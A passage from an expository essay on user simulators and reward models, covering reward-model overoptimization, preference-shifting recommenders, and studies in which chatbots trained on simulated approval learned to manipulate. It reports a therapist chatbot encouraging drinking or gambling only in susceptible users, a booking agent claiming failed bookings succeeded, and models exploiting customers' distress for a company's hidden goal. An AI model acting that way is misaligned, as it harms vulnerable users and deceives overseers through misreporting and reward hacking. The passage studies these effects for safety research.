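Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of tests in *SimGym*, from 50 Shopify shops that had each compared two visual designs. They sent 600 simulated shoppers into every shop to browse both versions. The simulated shoppers saw screenshots, remembered what they had done, and could put products in a cart. In 77% of the shops (95% interval 66% to 87%), the simulation correctly predicted which design would lead more visitors to put something in their cart. The correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.55 (interval 0.32 to 0.72).

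The simulation's accuracy depended heavily on data about real shoppers. The team had grouped each shop's past visitors by their clicks and worked out how sensitive to price they were, how long they browsed and what they valued. Without these profiles, the simulation was right in 44% of the shops, no better than chance. It was equally inaccurate when the simulated shoppers could not remember which pages they had visited, mostly because they kept returning to the same ones.

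The 77% figure is useful for deciding which designs deserve a real test. It is a less reliable guide to how the simulation would do on other shops, because the researchers left out minor redesigns and shops where prices or promotions changed at the same time. They also chose the number of simulated shoppers using the same 50 shops that produced the figure. But real A/B tests have errors too, so some of the simulation's apparent mistakes may be errors in the tests.

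Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, used a simulator to choose settings for a recommender system, then deployed them to real users. Their simulated users had daily schedules, moods and budgets, and the results followed those of 55 past A/B tests on a food platform more closely than earlier simulators' results did. After deployment, the share of recommendations that users viewed rose from 52.1% to 58.9%. Settings chosen by a standard measure of accuracy on old data raised it to 53.5%. This is encouraging because the improvement was measured on real users. But the team was ranking candidate settings for an existing system, where a simulator's errors have far less opportunity to do damage than they do in training a policy.

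### Why optimization widens the gap

Li and colleagues suggest that a program could generate new shop designs and use simulated shoppers to pick the most promising. The same simulator would be less reliable in this use than it was on the 50 designs that people had made.

Suppose a company is choosing among replies whose true quality has a standard deviation of one point, using a simulator whose estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation. If it picks the reply with the highest simulated score out of ten, that reply will score about 2.2 points above average in simulation but will really be only about 1.1 points better than average. If it picks from 10,000, the figures will be about 5.4 and 2.7. The gap between simulated and true quality grows from 1.1 points to 2.7 because a reply is more likely to come first if the simulator overrates it.

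The reply still improves in this example, so a wider gap need not mean a worse result. The result gets worse when a few of the errors are large. A simulator might be accurate about 999 replies in 1,000 and greatly overrate the other one. A search through ten random replies then has about a 1% chance of including an overrated one, compared with 63% for 1,000 replies and 99% for 5,000. If the simulator overrates these replies enough, the search will choose one whenever it finds one. Reinforcement learning is even better at finding them than a random search, because it uses each partial success to direct the rest of its search.

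Robot simulators have the same weakness, but when a policy finds a physically impossible grasp in simulation, an engineer can often see the error. An overrated reply to a simulated user can be harder to spot because it may look normal.

### Simulated raters

The best measurements of this effect come from reward models, which are simulated raters trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which replies people will like. Companies use them to train chatbots because nobody could rate the millions of replies that training produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how reward models go wrong. If people in the data tended to prefer longer replies, the reward model may learn to give longer replies higher scores. A chatbot trained on those scores will then write replies far longer than any in the data, and the reward model's scores for such replies are less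 reliable.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured how the true quality of replies changes as a chatbot moves away from its starting policy. It rises at first, roughly with the square root of the distance, and after some point it stops rising or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the turning point depends on the amount of data. They found that the improvement grows roughly in proportion to

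√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons between replies in the data and K is the distance between the new policy and the old one. K is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if both policies choose the same replies equally often. A policy that generates n replies and keeps the best has moved a distance of roughly log n.

The reasoning behind the formula is fairly simple. Aouad and colleagues treat the quality of each reply as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and only a fraction p of those will suit any particular question. The data contain no information about the rest. So even a perfect learner can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM replies, which limits the improvement to

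σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

A second limit, σ√(2K), comes from the distance K alone. Once K exceeds about log(pM), the policy is choosing among more replies than we can tell apart with the data. Increasing K further does not reliably improve the policy, which may begin to optimize for the reward model's errors.

More data helps very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable improvement by only about 41%.

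The team tested the formula with 1,000 questions and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, for reward models of three sizes and with both noisy and perfect comparisons. But the rater they treated as the truth was a language model with 70 billion parameters, so the experiment measures how far a small simulated rater departs from a large one. Both might differ from people in the same ways, and the experiment would not reveal that. The theory also assumes that the rater's preferences stay the same, so it doesn't cover people whose preferences change, such as those who get tired of compliments.

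The obvious response is to collect new ratings of the chatbot's current replies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. In the table-tennis project, too, the first round changed the simulated player most.

In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant gained 20 points when a plain role-player simulated the user and the judges were also simulated. The score alone doesn't show how much of that gain came from an unrealistic user and how much from judges that favored the wrong things. When a fine-tuned simulator replaced the role-player and the judges stayed the same, people did prefer the resulting assistant, so the simulated user was at least part of the problem.

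### The cost of staying close to past behaviour

If errors are worst far from the data, a designer can keep the policy close to the data. The Taobao team did this by penalizing large actions, and the DiDi team did it by lowering the reward where simulators disagreed. Companies that train chatbots usually penalize or limit K.

All of these methods give up some improvement in exchange for reliability. The second limit found by Aouad and colleagues quantifies this trade-off. With a K of 0.5, a policy can improve by at most σ, and it has to move four times as far, to a K of 2, before it could improve by 2σ. Shi and colleagues noticed the same trade-off in search, where a policy that hardly differs from the old one is predictable but not worth deploying. The best distance from the old policy depends on how good the simulator is, which usually only a test with real users can show.

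How the designer measures distance also matters. The Taobao penalty depends on the size of an action, which only roughly indicates how unusual it is, since customers may be familiar with a large action and never have seen a small one. K avoids this problem because it compares how often the two policies choose each action.

It would also catch the writing assistant that went from praising one essay in five to praising all of them, which a penalty on unfamiliar replies would miss. The assistant's K is log(1/0.2), or about 1.6 per essay. If the designer had limited K to 0.1, the assistant could have praised at most about 40% of essays. Users might still have noticed the change, but praise would have kept some of its meaning.

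*Sim-to-Real Interactive Recommendation via Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* corrects the simulator's rewards instead of restricting the policy. The correction allows for differences between how simulated and real users respond to recommendations. The method did about 33% better than its competitors on recorded datasets. But it can correct only differences that appear in the records, so it has the same problem with new policies as the simulator.

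Suh and colleagues suggest limiting the simulation instead. A simulated conversation could begin partway through a real one and continue for only a few exchanges, so the simulated user has less time to drift from how people behave. This would probably help with the next reply or two, but it would hide anything that takes many exchanges to develop, such as users losing trust in an assistant that praises everything.

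Another weakness of a limit on K is that designers normally apply it to the average over all users. The writing assistant could praise every essay by one user in twenty and treat everyone else as before. Its average K would be about 0.08, within the limit of 0.1. If those users were the ones who responded most strongly to praise, the assistant would get most of the possible gain from flattery, and a test of average satisfaction might show only a slight improvement.

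## When the system can change what the user wants

Another reason to doubt satisfaction as a measure is that an assistant can change what satisfies the people who rate it. A robot hand that drops the block has failed, whatever it did beforehand. But if a recommender system has led someone to like whatever it can supply most easily, that person will sincerely rate it highly.

Defining the reality gap as V\*(real) − V(π, real) assumes that one fixed reward function scores every policy. When the policy affects what a user prefers, someone has to decide which of the user's preferences V should include. A better simulator improves the estimate of V(π, real) but doesn't help with that decision.

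### Two days with Bob

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a man, Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or not. At first he values a day of conspiracy theories at −100. After one day of them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further day at +100. We can assume that a day without them is always worth 0 to him and compare two policies over two days, one that shows him conspiracy theories on both days and one that never does.

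The two days of conspiracy theories are worth −200 by Bob's initial preferences, so the feed should not show them, but +200 by the preferences he ends up with, so it should. If each day counts at the value Bob gives it on that day, the total is −100 + 100 = 0, which ties with not showing them, and a third day makes showing them better. A perfect simulator would predict all of these numbers but would not determine whether the feed should show Bob the conspiracy theories.

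Most readers will feel that Bob's initial preferences are the ones that count, because the feed manufactured the later ones. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a different story. Suppose the system gets Bob to take up running, which he hates on the first day and loves from then on. Many people would then favor his later preferences. The transition probabilities and rewards are the same in both stories, so more data about either won't reveal why the influence is wrong in one and welcome in the other.

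### Eight ways to score changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues call their formal model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds a set of cognitive states to the usual states and actions. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities become P(s′, θ′|s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

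Adding people's beliefs to the state restored a single transition rule for predicting how they would react, but adding their preferences does not settle which preferences count. A designer can write the reward as R(s, θ, a) and maximize the total as usual, but this scores each step by the user's preferences at that moment, and this rule turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including that one.

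| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards an early shift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock them in, or cause a shift the person then suffers from |
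| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still permit influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of that step, but the policy may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those of that step, with no regard for later steps | Permits influence that pays at once, and weakens the system |
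| Privileged reward | One set the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Maximizing initial reward can be unsafe, even though a system that ignores changes in preferences seems to have no reason to cause them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but once he lives as a poet he will dislike it. The system pushes him into poetry to satisfy his initial preferences and keeps him there, although he now values every further step at −10.

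Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces trust later, so a system with a short planning period will use it, and YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason. But Carroll and colleagues prove that if a one-way shift in preferences leads to a higher average reward per step than anything possible without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the shift once it plans far enough ahead. Any loss of reward during the shift is temporary, while the gain recurs at every later step.

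The last objective resembles the roboticists' answer to an unknown friction coefficient. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The system then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on. A gripper can meet a requirement like this by squeezing harder. But under Bob's initial preferences, any policy that ever shows him a conspiracy theory is worse than doing nothing, so only inaction passes.

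These examples show that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight will object to the wrong date both before and after the conversation. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. The difficulty is worst where the system's purpose is to influence people, as in teaching and therapy. A designer who allows only lessons that the pupil would approve of both before and after being taught may have to exclude most of them.

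In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose judging how a person's preferences develop instead of picking one set. One test is whether the person would endorse the changes on reflection. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants up to values that last for decades. This helps in some cases. A smoker who values her health can endorse losing her taste for cigarettes, so a designer could use her values to judge that change in her wants. But using her values this way comes close to choosing a privileged reward, and the designer would still have to find out what they are.

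### Penalizing shifts in a recommender

In their 2022 study of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues had already tried a compromise between several of these objectives. After learning from logs how preferences shift, they trained a recommender on the sum of three terms:

xᵀu_t + xᵀu_0 + xᵀu_t(random)

Here x is the item the user chose. The three terms are, in order, its value under the user's current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed on a feed of randomly chosen items. The random feed represents what would happen without the recommender. A recommender gains less from giving users a new taste if only the first term reflects that taste.

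The simulated users' preferences were directions on a circle. Users began near 130° and chose more predictably near 80° and 270°. Predictable users pick suitable items more reliably, so a recommender that plans ahead can score higher by moving people to those regions. Without the extra terms, the recommender scored 7.49 when judged by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have had under the random feed. With the extra terms, it scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures.

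The better scores on the last two measures are unsurprising, since the training rewarded both directly, and engagement fell by almost 30%. The results from replacing the true simulated users with the network fitted to logs are more informative. For a recommender trained in the network with the extra terms, the network estimated the three-part total at 15.15, and the true total was 15.52. For one trained without them, the estimate was 7.17, and the true total was 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly, but its estimate was much less accurate for the recommender that manipulated its users, presumably because that recommender moved them into states that were rare in the logs.

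None of the users' behaviour came from measurements of people. Carroll and colleagues took the rule for changing preferences from an economic theory in which people adopt preferences that are convenient for them. They also assumed a rule for how users choose items and gave it to the network, which did about as well with a slightly wrong version. They deliberately created regions where manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that real settings may have none. Simulating users this way is reasonable for testing a method, since nobody can check an estimate of preferences without knowing the true ones.

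The random feed is a more questionable assumption, because someone without a recommender might ask friends or read a newspaper. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied real people who repeatedly asked a language model for advice about relationships. Some of their perceptions, behaviours and attitudes changed whether or not the model was personalised. Comparing two versions of a system will miss any change that both versions cause, so researchers who want to know how preferences develop naturally need a group that doesn't use the system.

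Later simulators also depend on what their builders assume about change. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender using simulated users' predicted engagement as the reward. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, predicted interest in similar items fell sharply. The simulator evidently uses the history, but this test can't show how a real person's taste would change under the new recommender. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume instead that some users notice their opinions drifting and use the system less to limit the drift. A recommender trained on such users would presumably have an incentive for restraint that Bob's feed lacks.

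### Chatbots trained for simulated approval

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots as therapists, booking agents, advisers on risky decisions and partners for political discussion. In each round, a language model predicted how users would rate the chatbot's replies on a scale from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

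Within a few rounds, the therapist was encouraging users to gamble or drink if that was what they hoped to hear. The booking agent, whose booking tool always failed, learned to claim that bookings had gone through.

At first every simulated user rewarded such replies. This was unrealistic for the therapist chatbot, so the team reduced the share of susceptible users, eventually to 2%. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. On standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), it looked no worse than before training.

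One line in the rating model's instructions makes a user susceptible. In the overspending scenarios, it states that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Other users want the chatbot to advise against overspending. The chatbot never sees this line, but it does see user profiles, which describe susceptible users as gullible or dependent on their therapist.

Such a strong hint could have made the task too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other versions. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the first group even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations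 with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

### Memory and the rare user

A simple example shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If a chatbot can't tell users apart, encouraging everyone earns a higher average rating than giving everyone honest advice only when more than half of users are susceptible. If it can tell them apart, encouraging only the susceptible users raises each of their ratings by 6 points, however few of them there are. When 2% of users are susceptible, this raises the average rating by only 0.12, which someone watching the average could easily overlook.

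The chatbot needs evidence about users before it can target anyone. When 2% of users are susceptible, encouragement raises the chatbot's expected reward once a user's messages are more than 49 times as likely to come from a susceptible user as from another user. If each message is three times as likely to come from a susceptible user, four messages are enough, because 3⁴ is 81. When Williams and colleagues removed the profiles and left only faint hints, the chatbot distinguished users poorly after one message but well after two.

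The robot hand used its memory in a similar way to work out the size of the block. Training a policy with memory across many simulated systems brings it closer to the best behaviour for each one, and the theorems on domain randomization rely on this. This helps when the policy learns to grip a slippery block harder, but if the reward is a user's approval, the best-scoring behaviour towards a susceptible user is to exploit them. A designer who randomizes over users to make a chatbot robust may therefore also be training it to identify and manipulate the susceptible ones.

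The obvious remedy is to hide the information that distinguishes users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) shows what can happen then. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a chatbot for empathetic conversation on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50% across training runs, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether they were at fault.

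The original model told 34% of the posters whom readers had found at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate about the same, and each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised it by three to four points. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The rate rose by 11 points for posters who asked for it and by 13 for those who made no request.

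The chatbot could still distinguish people at fault from others as well as before, but it gave everyone more benefit of the doubt. The effect is more gradual than in the calculation above, where a chatbot that can't tell users apart changes its behaviour all at once when half of them are susceptible. Disputes vary in how clear they are, so a few more validation-seekers probably change the chatbot's response only in the unclear ones.

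When users stated their goals during training, the chatbot instead flattered selectively. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with users who had other goals. Hiding the goals therefore led it to flatter everyone, including people who wanted the opposite, though less than it flattered known validation-seekers.

### Susceptibility that nobody measured

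Very little in these simulated users comes from measurements of people. The same is true of the simulated audiences for whom El and Zou trained models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts.

| Experiment | Taken from real people | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues (recommender) | Nothing | How users choose, how their preferences change and where they are most predictable |
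| Williams and colleagues | Nothing | Users' situations, their ratings and the share who are susceptible |
| Zhang and colleagues | The Reddit posts and verdicts used for testing | Users' hidden goals, their reactions and the mix of goals in training |
| El and Zou | Product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, plus a later test of the sales pitches | The audience's personas, opinions and choices |

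Researchers who don't know how susceptible people are can try several values, as Zhang and colleagues did with the share of users who seek validation. This produces a useful conditional forecast: if 10% of users wanted validation and rewarded it as the simulated users do, endorsement of people at fault would rise by three or four points. But the experiment can't show whether the real share is 5% or 40%, or how strongly real people reward validation. The default share in their training environment, 24.6%, is just the share of its 500 written profiles that have validation as a goal.

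Varying the friction coefficient in simulation doesn't reveal its true value, but the engineer only needs a policy that holds the box, and can test the policy on the real box. An estimate of how much harm a chatbot would do depends on how susceptible users are, so averaging over a range of guesses about susceptibility gives a result that depends on those guesses.

Williams and colleagues also assume that each simulated user is either susceptible or not and never changes, which may be wrong. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that compliance with manipulative messages varied with cues such as authority and urgency even when the task was comparable, and that some effects persisted a week later. It suggests that vulnerability may not be a fixed trait. If so, a chatbot might make a user susceptible rather than find one who already is, and a simulator with two fixed types of user could not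 show this.

Simulated people may also give in too easily. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in 1,000 scenarios, includes psychological vulnerabilities in its simulated users' profiles and notes that these users may not resist in the complex ways real people do. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a finding that simulated customers voice half as much resistance as real people who decide not to buy. A testbed could therefore overstate how well crude pressure works. It could also miss a tactic that depends on loneliness or habit if the profiles leave those out.

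Experiments on people can supply some of the missing numbers, though there are limits on what researchers may try. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from language models with a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would have chosen the worse option anyway, between 56% and 67% would choose it after such advice. A simulator's builder could check simulated users against that result, at least for similar decisions.

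### What a testbed can show without accurate people

Williams and colleagues defend their simulated users by saying that they want to know whether harmful behaviour can emerge from this kind of training, not how often it would. For that purpose, it is enough if a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. This is a good defence with respect to the share of susceptible users. Targeting appeared even at 2% and showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares, so the conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the real figure. The study also used a real training method with its simulated users.

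The argument still depends on some people rewarding harmful replies, which is easy to believe. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who evaluated them. Targeting also requires that susceptible people be recognisable from what they write. In Zhang and colleagues' training conversations, predicting the user's goal from the opening message had a balanced accuracy of only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody knows the figure for real users, who may reveal more about themselves over months than a simulated user does in two messages. As with reward models, some of the behaviour learned in training may please only the simulated rater.

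A test can rely less on simulated people by leaving out their reactions. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 language models a company's hidden goal and a written message from a customer, and examined only the reply. In one case, a customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the company wants to promote the voucher. Fourteen of the models pushed the company's goals, and twelve of them used customers' distress or money troubles as an argument. Because the test doesn't simulate customers' reactions, errors in a user simulator can't undermine this evidence about the models. The test also doesn't show whether customers would give in, and Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

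El and Zou tested their result on people. The simulated audience preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in about 55.9% of comparisons, and people preferred them in 520 of 925, or 56.2%. El and Zou also found that harmful content, such as false claims about a product, increased in nine out of ten cases. But the model they tested on people misrepresented products in only 2.6% of its pitches, compared with 2.3% before training. That difference is far too small to explain why people preferred its pitches, so the test confirms that the model's pitches persuaded people, but not that deception was what persuaded them. Participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and had no chance to find out that a claim was false.

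The defence is much weaker when a testbed finds no manipulation. The simulated users may lack the weakness a chatbot would exploit in people, or the training may be too poor to find it. Williams and colleagues expected more manipulation in conversations of up to ten steps, but saw no significant increase over conversations of one or two. They blame unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

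Comparisons between safeguards also depend on accurate simulated people. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking agent stopped lying about failed bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter can therefore replace an obvious tactic with a subtler one. Whether the filter would leave real customers better off depends on how many would have noticed the lie and how many would be put off by the remark about the weather. In the experiment, a language model generated both reactions.
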